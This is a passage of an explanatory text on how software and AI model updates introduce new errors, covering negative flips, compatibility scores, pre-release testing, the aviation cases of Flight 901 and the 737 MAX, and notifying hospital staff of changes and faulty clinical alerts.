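A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues summarise these cases in a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

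compatibility score = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

The negative flip rate is usually 1 minus the score. Some researchers divide by all cases instead, which gives a smaller number, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

The score counts every flip because developers rarely know where each user trusts the system. Ideally, they would count only the flips that occur where a particular user trusts it. The score also weights an error on a trivial case the same as one that could kill a patient.

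The score needs to be compared with the new version's accuracy. If a new version is right 85% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the old version's, it will keep about 85% of the old version's correct answers by chance. A score of 85% would then be no evidence that the two versions behave alike.

Ordinary retraining can make a model lose more than half of the answers it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. Every model improved. One mortality model's chance of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived rose from 68% to 77%, yet it kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. The other models kept between 53% and 76%. Few real updates multiply the training data by 25, so 40% is probably not typical, but the improvement in ranking would not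 have revealed the loss.

### Making new errors cost more in training

A model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The standard loss for one case, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It takes no account of earlier versions, so the new model has no reason to preserve what they got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, D:

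total loss = L + λ × D

D equals L if the old version got the case right, and 0 if it did not. The developer chooses λ, so each case that the old version got right counts 1 + λ times. Suppose the new model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, for a loss of about 2.3. With λ set to 1, the loss is about 4.6 if the old version got the case right.

Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but a model trained this way also copies the old one's mistakes. When they used the penalty instead, raising its weight λ at first made the update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but the loss grew as they raised λ further. A developer can therefore often make an update more compatible with almost no loss of accuracy, but cannot make it fully compatible without losing more.

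Newer methods have the same limit. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that must learn extra categories, which tends to blur the boundaries between existing ones. Its method keeps the old categories further apart and has the new model learn from the correct predictions of both the old model and a freshly trained one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rate of new errors fell from 9.15% to 6.09%, with overall error almost unchanged at about 33%.

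When training penalizes new errors, a large enough improvement elsewhere can offset any number of them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) instead caps the negative flip rate. For a cancer detector, a cap seems the better choice because a hospital can state in advance how many new errors it will accept. But a hospital that buys a finished model can't set the penalty or the cap during training, so it can only measure the result.

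### How often upgrades bring new errors

Recent work suggests that updates to language models often introduce new errors, and that the number of errors is hard to predict. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates of small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Between 2.6% and 55.2% of previously correct answers became wrong. The highest figure came from a set of mathematics problems on which the update raised overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the older models got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right.

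Larger commercial models show a similar spread. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, compared the grades with human ones, and kept the instructions the same throughout. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of all grades went from right to wrong. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, 28% did. That is roughly half of the grades the older model had got right. (The paper describes the 28% as a share of the right grades, but its own accuracy figures rule that out.)

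The instructions made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues had the models work through a list of questions about each passage before grading it, the same GPT update turned only 11.5% of grades from right to wrong, and overall accuracy rose. A supplier's test of a new model is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave with a hospital's own instructions.

A system that consults documents can also lose right answers when its language model stays the same. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) tested three newer search methods as replacements for a keyword search, using three collections of questions. Each new method found relevant passages for more questions than the keyword search did, but failed on some that the keyword search had handled. The new methods failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of those previously handled questions when only the top result counted, and on 1.9% to 12.4% when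 the top ten counted.

In those figures, a search succeeds if it finds any relevant passage. Many questions in one collection need several passages to answer. When Irankhah and Arif required all the needed passages to appear in the top ten, the losses for that collection rose from about 2% to between 12% and 17%. A hospital whose software has to find both a guideline and its exceptions should use the stricter count.

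Irankhah and Arif also checked whether the lost passages affected the final answers of a small language model. Between 15% and 21% of the failed searches turned a right answer into a wrong one. In most of the other cases, the model had been wrong even with the old passages. Of the 79 questions it had answered correctly with them, it now got 76 wrong. A better language model would have answered more questions correctly with the old passages, so the failed searches could have caused more new errors.

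One remedy is to keep some of the old search results. On one collection, alternating old and new results within the same ten places cut one method's losses from 143 questions to 40 and increased its overall gain. On the other two collections, mixing them reduced the gain.

Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that software could use to predict which answers an update had broken, so that it could send those cases to a person or back to the old version. They found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, the better signal was more often how far the update had shifted the probabilities the model gives to each word. The best signal also depended on the update. Sheng and Lu suggest a reason, which they have not tested. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's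 confidence in it covers most of what matters, but a program can look fluent throughout and fail because of one line.

The signals are also weaker in practice than they first appear. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence ranked a negative flip as riskier than an unbroken answer 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers looked only at questions the old model had got right. Nobody knows in advance whether the old model will be right about a new patient, and without that information the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model and saw a clear gain in only one of three trials, because the old model got some of those requests wrong where the new one had been right. Finding new errors still requires cases with known answers.

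### Working through the Fibresolve update

The update of Fibresolve is an example of how to count new errors from published figures. Fibresolve is software that checks chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2, which its maker developed under a predetermined change control plan, also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports results for both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions gave the same result for 96.7% of patients.

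The number of negative flips follows from these percentages. Version 1 correctly identified 34 of the 83 patients with IPF and cleared 188 of the 217 without it, so it was right 222 times. Version 2 identified 37 and cleared 191, so it was right 228 times. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of the 300 patients, which means 10 verdicts changed. Because each verdict is either positive or negative, every change either corrected an error or created one. The number of correct verdicts rose by 6, so there must have been 8 corrections and 2 new errors, or negative flips.

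The published confidence intervals show that the new errors were one missed patient with IPF and one false alarm. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly redrawing patients at random from the sample and comparing the two versions each time. If version 2 had made no new errors on patients with IPF, no redraw could have shown a fall in sensitivity, but the interval for sensitivity extends below zero. The same reasoning applies to specificity, whose interval also extends below zero.

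| Patients | Version 1 right | Version 2 right | Corrected | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 with IPF | 34 | 37 | 4 | 1 |
| 217 without IPF | 188 | 191 | 4 | 1 |
| All 300 | 222 | 228 | 8 | 2 |

Version 2 kept 220 of version 1's 222 correct verdicts, a compatibility score of about 99%. The score is calculated from rounded percentages, not published, but only one whole number of patients fits each percentage. It is a very good score, since version 2 is right about 76% of the time and would have kept only about 76% of those verdicts if its errors were unrelated to version 1's. The design helps, because version 2 includes version 1 as a component and uses it alone when a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. With only 222 cases, however, the true rate of new errors could plausibly be as high as 3%.

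The paper's statistical tests could have missed a much worse update. One of them, McNemar's test, compared how often each version gave a positive verdict. Both did so 63 times, because five patients went from positive to negative and five went the other way, so the p-value was 1.00, meaning no sign of a difference. The result would have been the same if those ten changes had been five newly missed patients and five new false alarms. Applying the test to right and wrong verdicts would have compared the eight corrections with the two new errors. That gives a p-value of about 0.11, so ten changes are too few to establish that version 2 is better.

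The other test checked whether version 2 was worse than version 1 by more than 10 percentage points. In 83 patients, that margin is about 8 more missed cases, nearly a quarter of the 34 that version 1 found. Because the test allows for chance, the observed loss would have to be somewhat smaller than that to pass, but version 2 could still pass with a loss that most doctors would want to know about.

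The margin also applies only to the net change. Suppose a new version missed 10 of the 34 patients that version 1 had found but found 10 others that version 1 had missed. Its sensitivity would be the same and, by a standard approximation, it would pass, but its compatibility score among patients with IPF would be 71%.

### The order of tests before release

It makes sense to run the least demanding test first, so that a bad version fails before experts spend time on it. In this test, both versions process a fixed set of cases with settled answers. For the prescribing software, these might be several hundred past prescriptions for which pharmacists have agreed whether a warning should appear. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) notes that exhaustive testing can become impractical once a system is part of specialised work, and that updates then often go out with little or no notice. A few hundred cases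 are still manageable. If the new version makes no errors on 300 cases that the old one got right, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of new errors on such cases is below about 1%, provided the cases resemble those of its own patients.

Like any test data, these cases must stay out of training. In *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, researchers ran saved ultrasound scans through an updated version of the diagnostic software and found that it agreed better with the human assessor. But the manufacturer had improved the software partly with data from the study's hospital, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain would carry over to other patients. Even a test set kept out of training becomes less reliable if a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between candidate versions. A hospital can avoid this by withholding some cases from the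 supplier and replacing part of the set each year.

The reviewer next compares the versions within subgroups, because an overall average can hide new errors concentrated in one group. Both of Fibresolve's new errors were among the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the image quality its maker intends it for. The fall in false alarms also came from one group, patients whose lung disease doctors could not classify. Without them, both versions had a specificity of 90.2%. These numbers are too small to prove much, but a reviewer can use them to decide where to collect more cases.

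A larger study of breast screening shows how much subgroups can differ. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a commercial system on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. The newer version was more accurate overall. Among 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the number with the highest risk score rose from 642 to 689, and only 11 lost that score. Among 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening round had failed to find them, 24 lost the highest score and 23 gained it, so the total changed only from 90 to 89. If the highest score counts as a correct answer, the update's compatibility score is 98% for the cancers found at screening and 73% for the interval cancers.

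After the subgroup results, experts should read the new errors one by one, because a count does not show how much harm each would do. In the Norwegian study, the totals alone, 90 and 89, would have given an expert no reason to look. Radiologists had found the 11 cancers in the first group without the software's help, but 20 of the 24 interval cancers that lost the highest score had looked normal to both radiologists, so the old version's score might have been the only warning. Larsen and colleagues did not check whether the software had marked the right place in the image, so some of those high scores may have been luck.

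Reading the errors can also reveal a pattern that someone can fix or warn users about. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort thousands of new grading errors by cause and checked a sample of 50 themselves. With the simpler instructions, 31% of the errors came from giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. With the list of questions, 18% came from sound reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it. The first kind of error is worth explaining to users, and ordinary software might catch the second. If experts can't explain an error that could seriously harm a patient, they have a good reason to refuse the update.

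The last test is silent running, in which the new version processes live cases beside the old one while staff see only the old version's outputs. It can reveal problems that stored cases cannot, such as those caused by a new scanner or a kidney-function field that no longer refreshes. When verdicts are either positive or negative, every negative flip is a disagreement, so experts only have to review the cases where the two versions disagree. At Fibresolve's rate, that would be about 33 patients in every 1,000.

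Experts should judge these disagreements from the patient's record, not just from what happened afterwards, because the old version is still influencing care. Otherwise, a sepsis alarm that led to successful early treatment could look like the old version's false alarm. Silent running also has to last long enough to include uncommon kinds of patient, which may take months at a small hospital. It cannot show whether doctors will rely on the new version in the right places, because they have not yet seen its outputs. The hospital can only learn that by putting the new version into use, preferably on a few wards first.

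## Telling operators what has changed

When a new version goes into use, the people who work with it still expect it to behave like the old one. If a familiar kind of patient then gets an unfamiliar result, a doctor who does not know about the update will look for the reason in the patient. Even a doctor who knows about it has to work out which version is wrong.

### Update opacity

Hatherley calls this second problem update opacity. It occurs when expert users cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input.

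Hatherley's main example is a patient who matches an earlier one in every relevant respect but gets a different diagnosis from the updated system. A doctor who works at two hospitals can see the same thing on a single day if the hospitals' copies of the system have learnt from different local patients. The doctor cannot assume in either case that the newer or more local copy is right.

Many systems come with a tool that explains their outputs, for example by highlighting the part of a scan that most influenced the result. These tools explain only the current version. Suppose a sepsis alert adds up points, and an update lowers its threshold from 10 points to 8. A patient who scores 9, with 5 points from a blood test and 4 from fast breathing, now triggers an alert. The explanation lists the blood test and the breathing, just as it would have before the update. The patient triggers an alert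 now because the threshold is lower, but a user can find that out only by comparing the versions.

Human experts also change their minds without telling anyone, and committees rewrite guidelines without giving their reasons. Hatherley still expects more of software, because a colleague can answer questions about a change of advice, while a model usually can't, and because one model can affect millions of decisions. Hatherley also grants that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, frequent and unexplained changes to the rules on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful.

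*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) traces the problem to three kinds of failure: nobody recorded what changed, the record did not reach the user in time, or the user received it but could not make sense of it or had no time to read it. Only the last has much to do with how complicated modern models are. In the best-known aviation case, the change was to a single pair of coordinates, which any pilot could have understood.

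### Air New Zealand Flight 901

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus, a volcano on Ross Island, killing all 257 people on board. About six hours before departure, the airline had moved the route's southernmost waypoint by 27 miles without telling the crew.

The airline's ground computer stored the route as a list of waypoints. Before each flight, the crew received a printout and typed the coordinates into the aircraft's navigation computer, which could then steer the aircraft along the route. The southernmost waypoint was near McMurdo Station, an American base on the far side of Ross Island. New Zealand's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981) gives the history of that waypoint.

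| Period | Longitude of the waypoint | Where the track led |
|---|---|---|
| First two flights of 1977 | 166°48′ E, an airfield | Over Ross Island |
| From October 1977 | 166°41′ E, a radio beacon | Over Ross Island |
| 1978 until the night before the crash | 164°48′ E | Down McMurdo Sound, over flat sea ice |
| 28 November 1979 | 166°58′ E, a military navigation aid called a TACAN | Over Ross Island, towards Mount Erebus |

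The airline's chief navigator said the third position was a typing error, 164 instead of 166, made when the airline put its flight plans on computer. Peter Mahon, the judge who led the Royal Commission, thought it more likely that the navigation staff had chosen the position because it kept aircraft clear of high ground, but he made no firm finding. Either way, the position stayed in the computer for 14 months.

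Captain Jim Collins and First Officer Greg Cassin attended the airline's briefing 19 days before the flight. According to the Office of Air Accidents Investigation's *Aircraft Accident Report No. 79-139* (1980), the briefing described a route almost directly over Erebus, with a minimum altitude of 16,000 feet. But the maps the pilots saw there showed a track well to the west of the mountain, and the sample flight plan contained the western coordinates. Mahon found that Collins plotted the western track on his own maps the night before he flew.

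Another captain, Simpson, had attended the same briefing and flew to Antarctica on 14 November. He noticed that the waypoint was about 27 miles from the TACAN and suggested that the airline tell its crews about the distance. He did not think the waypoint was wrong, but the airline corrected it instead of notifying crews. A flight manager, Captain Johnson, testified that he had understood Simpson to be recommending the TACAN as a better position. Johnson said he believed the waypoint was already close to the TACAN, so the correction would move it only 2.1 miles, too little to mention to Collins.

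At that latitude, a degree of longitude is about 12.6 nautical miles wide. Johnson said he had in mind a change of 10 minutes of longitude, or 2.1 miles. The actual change was 2 degrees and 10 minutes, or 27 miles.

### Why the crew did not notice

The printout Collins received on the morning of the flight contained the new coordinates. To notice the change, he would have had to compare one longitude in a page of figures with the plan from the briefing, or plot the route again. Nobody had given him a detailed map with the computer's track drawn on it.

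The crew did check the navigation system, at the Balleny Islands and again at Cape Hallett on the Antarctic coast, and it was as accurate as usual. These checks confirmed that the aircraft was following the coordinates in the system, but not that those were the coordinates Collins had plotted. The crew made both checks before the last leg, the only part of the outward route that had changed.

None of the pilots had been to Antarctica before. Mahon thought that if Collins had, he would have recognised Beaufort Island and realised the track was different. The American air traffic controllers at McMurdo also did not know about the change. Earlier flight plans had listed the waypoint's coordinates, but this one listed only the name "McMurdo". The controllers believed the aircraft would come down the Sound and invited it to descend to 1,500 feet, where they reported visibility of 40 miles.

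The air below the cloud was clear, but the crew faced a whiteout. When a white overcast lies above unbroken snow, light reflects back and forth between them, which eliminates shadows and often hides the horizon. The slope ahead probably looked like the flat ice the pilots expected. Collins had just decided to climb away when the ground-proximity alarm sounded. In later simulator flights, experienced pilots could not avoid the mountain in the time left.

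The crew did have some clues. The instruments displayed the aircraft's latitude and longitude. Short-range radio contact kept failing because the mountain was in the way. Experts from the manufacturer believed the weather radar would have shown high ground to anyone who studied it. But the crew had no particular reason to look for a mountain, because their maps showed it well to one side.

### The dispute over blame

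Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents, concluded that the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area where the surface and horizon were hard to make out, while the crew was unsure of its position. The airline allowed descents to 6,000 feet only in good weather and in an area beyond the mountain. According to NZHistory's *Erebus disaster*, Chippindale later explained that "probable cause" meant the last thing that made the accident inevitable. The newspaper report *Briefing on white-outs criticised at hearing* says that at a hearing in July 1980 he would not agree that the unannounced change was a more probable cause, or even that anyone had failed to inform the crew.

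Mahon reached the opposite conclusion. He found that the "single dominant and effective cause" was the mistake of the airline officials who programmed the aircraft to fly at the mountain and did not tell the crew. He gave little weight to the altitude limits because the airline's pilots regularly flew at 1,500 to 3,000 feet near McMurdo, and he was satisfied that its managers knew. The airline had paid to distribute nearly a million copies of a publication with an article describing one of these low flights.

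Mahon also rejected Johnson's account of the 2.1 miles and accused airline witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies". Te Ara's *The Erebus disaster* notes that the Court of Appeal decided he had exceeded his terms of reference, and that a higher court upheld its judgment. The courts did not review his finding on the cause of the crash.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Mahon accepted that the aircraft would have been safe at 16,000 feet. But pilots routinely ignored that minimum altitude on flights that the airline advertised, so it gave little protection, and there was no mountain on the track that Collins had plotted. The airline gave the crew the right coordinates but did not tell them that these differed from the ones they had studied.

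The change was also, on paper, a correction, because it restored the route that the regulator had approved. It made the flight more dangerous because the pilots had learnt the uncorrected route.

The airline had a working way to tell pilots about changes. On 8 November, Johnson had sent them all a written notice that the McMurdo radio beacon was no longer available, and investigators found a copy in the cockpit wreckage. (The beacon was still transmitting.) The New Zealand Royal Commission could not find any memorandum ordering or reporting a change to the waypoint in two years, and Mahon blamed this lack of written communication for the failure to tell Collins.

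### The 28-day cycle

Officially published navigation data change on a timetable. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, requires countries to bring significant planned changes to routes, navigation aids and procedures into force on common dates 28 days apart. Countries must send out the details at least 42 days ahead, so that users have them at least 28 days before the change. For major changes, ICAO recommends 56 days' notice. Suppliers use this time to prepare the data files that airlines load into their aircraft. Pilots can check on a cockpit display that the data are in date.

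With a timetable like this, people know when to look for changes and have time to object. It would not have saved Flight 901, however, because ICAO's dates apply to what national authorities publish. The official position of the TACAN had not changed, but the airline had changed its own route file. The timetable also doesn't ensure that the data are right, so a scheduled update can put a wrong coordinate in every aircraft at once.

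Urgent and temporary changes cannot wait for the next date, so authorities issue them as separate notices, often in large numbers. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night mistook a taxiway for the runway and pulled up just in time to avoid four airliners waiting there. The runway beside the correct one was closed and dark. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had not effectively reviewed the closure notice, which was on page 8 of a 27-page package.

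A hospital could use a similar timetable for its dose tables and locked models, but not for anything updated continuously. The timetable would have one release day a month, a notice several weeks before it, and a separate channel for urgent corrections.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Operators can also be misled when a function changes after someone has decided that they don't need to know about it. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward on the wing, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

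Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, steep manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could activate regardless of g-force, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. It could activate again seconds after a pilot had countered it. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

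In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that sets pilot training for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, on the understanding that MCAS would operate only in extreme conditions. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the differences from older 737s small. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives noted in its final report of September 2020 that Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training.

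The training group learned about the wider version only after the first crash. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Other FAA staff knew some of the details. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had given the information in fragments to disconnected groups, which made its implications hard to recognise.

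On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. One sensor gave a false reading, and the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure, and would react within seconds. But MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently, whereas pilots associated a runaway with continuous movement, and the false reading set off several other alarms. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included these alarms. Indonesia's investigators listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training among the contributing factors.

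The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault, switched off the electric trim that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. They did not mention switching off the trim in their written report, so the next crew could not learn from what they had done.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA issued notices that described the symptoms and pointed to the existing procedure but didn't name MCAS. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a similar sensor failure just after take-off. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the notices advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators judged that Boeing had provided inadequate training on the differences between the older 737 and the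 MAX. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

Telling people about a dangerous function does not make up for a poor design. The Ethiopian crew had some warning, unlike the Lion Air crew, but they had to apply it within minutes, among several alarms, in a situation they had never practised. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training, a fuller manual and changes to MCAS itself, which now compares two sensors.

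### Comparing versions and reporting changes

Hatherley considers explanations that directly compare two versions of a model. Such a tool would explain why the current version gave a patient one diagnosis when the earlier version gave a similar patient another. Few such tools exist, and like today's explanation tools, they would only approximate a model's reasoning. A plausible but wrong account of a change could make a doctor trust a bad update. The explanations would also add to what a busy person has to read.

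A simpler tool would run the old version in the background for a few weeks and let users see its output next to the new one. This doesn't explain why the two outputs differ, but a doctor can see when a patient's result depends on the update, and that is a good time to ask a colleague or order another test. The old version should not run for long if the developer replaced it because it had become unreliable.

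Hatherley argues that in high-stakes work, a model simple enough for people to follow may often be the best option. The developer of a points score, for example, can publish the old and new points side by side, and anyone can work out why a patient's result changed. Critics object that simple models are less accurate, though how often this is true is disputed. A small loss of accuracy may also be worth accepting if users make better decisions with the simpler model.

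Another remedy is for the developer to issue an "update card" after each update, listing new accuracy figures, changes in the training data, and new limitations. If a system changes every other day, nobody can keep the cards up to date, let alone read them. Hatherley also doubts that the cards would help much with a particular patient, since they describe the model in general. This is less of a problem if the card names the kinds of case in which the model's answers changed, which the developer can find by running the old and new versions on the same test set.

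Developers can also reduce how much they need to explain by aiming for a high compatibility score, though some of the new version's improvement may be lost. Their explanations also have to reach readers. Dabek and colleagues found that revised labelling was the most common method, but it may not reach them.

### Choosing which changes to announce

A hospital with 40 systems that each change once a month would have 40 notices a month to send. If it sent them all to everyone, staff would soon stop reading them, and if it sent none, some staff would rely on a system that no longer behaves as they remember. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding which changes to announce.

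The developer first chooses a set of measures that describe whether the system works properly, such as its accuracy, its performance in subgroups, and how well people can oversee it. The values of these measures place the system in one of a few levels. An update that moves it to a different level triggers a serious response, such as a new assessment or a return to the old version. Most updates stay within a level, and for these the developer calculates how far the measures have moved from their values when the system first went into use:

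announce the update if distance(measures at first use, measures now) > threshold

In its simplest form, the distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, whether up or down. Suppose an update raises a sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 81%, leaves its specificity at 90%, and lowers its sensitivity in patients over 75 from 78% to 70%. The distance is 1 + 0 + 8 = 9 percentage points, so staff get a notice if the threshold is 5. If the developer had not measured the over-75s separately, the distance would have been 1 and staff would not have been notified.

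The rule can therefore miss any change that its measures do not capture. In the Norwegian breast-screening study, for example, the share of interval cancers with the highest risk score barely changed between the two versions, although nearly a quarter of these cancers gained or lost that score. So the measures should include the share of cases in which the two versions disagree.

Choosing which version to compare an update with is a more serious problem. Users remember the version they have been working with, which may not be the one that first went into use. The first computerised waypoint for McMurdo should have been at the airfield or the beacon, and the final move put it within a few miles of both. Comparing the new position with either would have shown almost no change, so no notice would have been required. Johnson gave a similar reason for not telling Collins. That reasoning was wrong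 because the position Collins had learnt was 27 miles from the new one. It would be better to compare each update with the last version that users knew about, and to keep that version as the reference until the next notice, so that small unannounced changes add up until they cross the threshold.

The threshold for notifying staff can also vary with the kind of change. It should be lower for changes that remove warnings than for changes that add them, because staff cannot question an alert that never appears.

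Ferrario and Hatherley would vary the amount of detail by reader. In their example, a system helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After new scanner software changes the images, the developer retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The doctor sees a short banner saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, and can open a summary with one tap. Managers responsible for the system receive a structured report, and auditors can consult the full record.

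The banner would be more useful if it gave the direction of the change, because a doctor with minutes to decide may not tap for the details. Ferrario and Hatherley also want recipients to acknowledge each notice, so that an investigator can later establish who knew what. They imagine a junior doctor who sends an elderly stroke patient to the wrong place four days after an update that nobody mentioned. A record of acknowledgements would help there, but people often click "OK" just to clear a message from the screen. If a hospital treats that click as proof of understanding, it shifts the blame to the doctor without passing on the knowledge. Before sending an important notice, the hospital could ask a few nurses and doctors to read it and predict how the new version will handle three sample patients, then rewrite the notice if they predict wrongly.

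### A specimen notice

The following notice is for an invented update to a hospital's sepsis alert. A one-line version would appear beside the alert for the first month: "Changed 12 January: may miss sepsis in over-75s with slightly raised lactate."

| Sepsis alert: change from Tuesday 12 January 2027, 10:00 | |
|---|---|
| What changed | The laboratory's new lactate test gives higher readings than the old one. We have raised the lactate level that triggers the alert, to avoid false alarms. |
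| Which patients | All adults. The change matters most for patients over 75 whose lactate is only slightly raised. |
| New errors to expect | The alert may not appear for some of these patients who do have sepsis. We tested both versions on 120 past sepsis cases in patients over 75. The old version caught 90 and the new one caught 84. It missed 9 that the old one had caught, and caught 3 that the old one had missed. |
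| What to do | Do not take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient over 75 is safe. If you suspect sepsis, start the usual checks and call the senior doctor, whatever the screen shows. |
| Whom to tell | If the alert misses a patient or makes no sense to you, press "Report this alert" or ring the sepsis lead on extension 4120, day or night. You will get a reply within two working days. If a patient is in danger, call the emergency team first. |

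## Finding errors after release

Hospitals learn about most faulty alerts from the people who use them. Users complain when an alert appears for the wrong patient, but they see nothing wrong on the screen when one is missing, so that fault can last for years.

### An alert that stopped appearing

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert for patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid gland. The alert suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the code in the alert's rule.

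Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) explain in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* why the fault was so hard to see. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. It failed only for patients who started the drug later, and none of them were due a test for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

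The fault came to light by accident in February 2013, more than three years after the code changed. Wright was demonstrating the software, and the alert did not appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. The alert had appeared 23,519 times during the fault, and the researchers estimated from its normal rate that it should have appeared 33,293 times. (The roughly 9,800 missing alerts affected fewer patients than that, because one patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly.)

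The researchers then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts. One that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to its rule, apparently by mistake. Neither condition had a value to match, so the rule could never be true. The hospital's change log did not include the edit or its removal, and the automatic audit log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. They estimated that about 177,000 alerts had failed to appear over 850 days.

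Staff noticed the opposite fault, unneeded recommendations, much sooner. After a software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many users reported such errors immediately. In another case, a drug classification service failed after a restart, and the software began suggesting drugs such as aspirin for patients who already took them. Users reported this almost at once, but the hospital took 19 days to fix it.

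Other hospitals had similar problems. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had seen at least one such malfunction and 19 saw them at least once a year. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the hospitals, while ongoing testing had revealed them at only 9. None of the officers was totally confident that their hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, so the survey cannot establish how common malfunctions are nationally.

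*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including changed codes and faults during upgrades. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine faults in how alerts handled the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body, so a rule might treat an eye drop like a tablet.

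In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) describe a screening method they developed for a large health system, prompted by the number of alerts that staff override. Overrides can help find alerts that appear when they shouldn't, but not alerts that never appear.

For those, a hospital can deliberately repeat Wright's accidental test. After every change to a code, rule or program, software creates fictional patients who should trigger each alert and checks that they do. The patients must be new, because a stored test patient might still carry code 40 and pass. Wright and colleagues also recommend retesting rules that nobody meant to change, which would have exposed the lead-test fault, and using a tool that lists every rule that depends on a code before anyone changes that code.

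### When a useful alert distorts the records

A fictional patient has a known right answer, but a hospital has to check predictions about real patients by comparing them with outcomes. That comparison is hard to interpret because a useful prediction changes the outcome.

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without it. It flags 180 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

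| | Patients | Would deteriorate without the alert | Deteriorate according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 80 (44%) | 20 (11%) |
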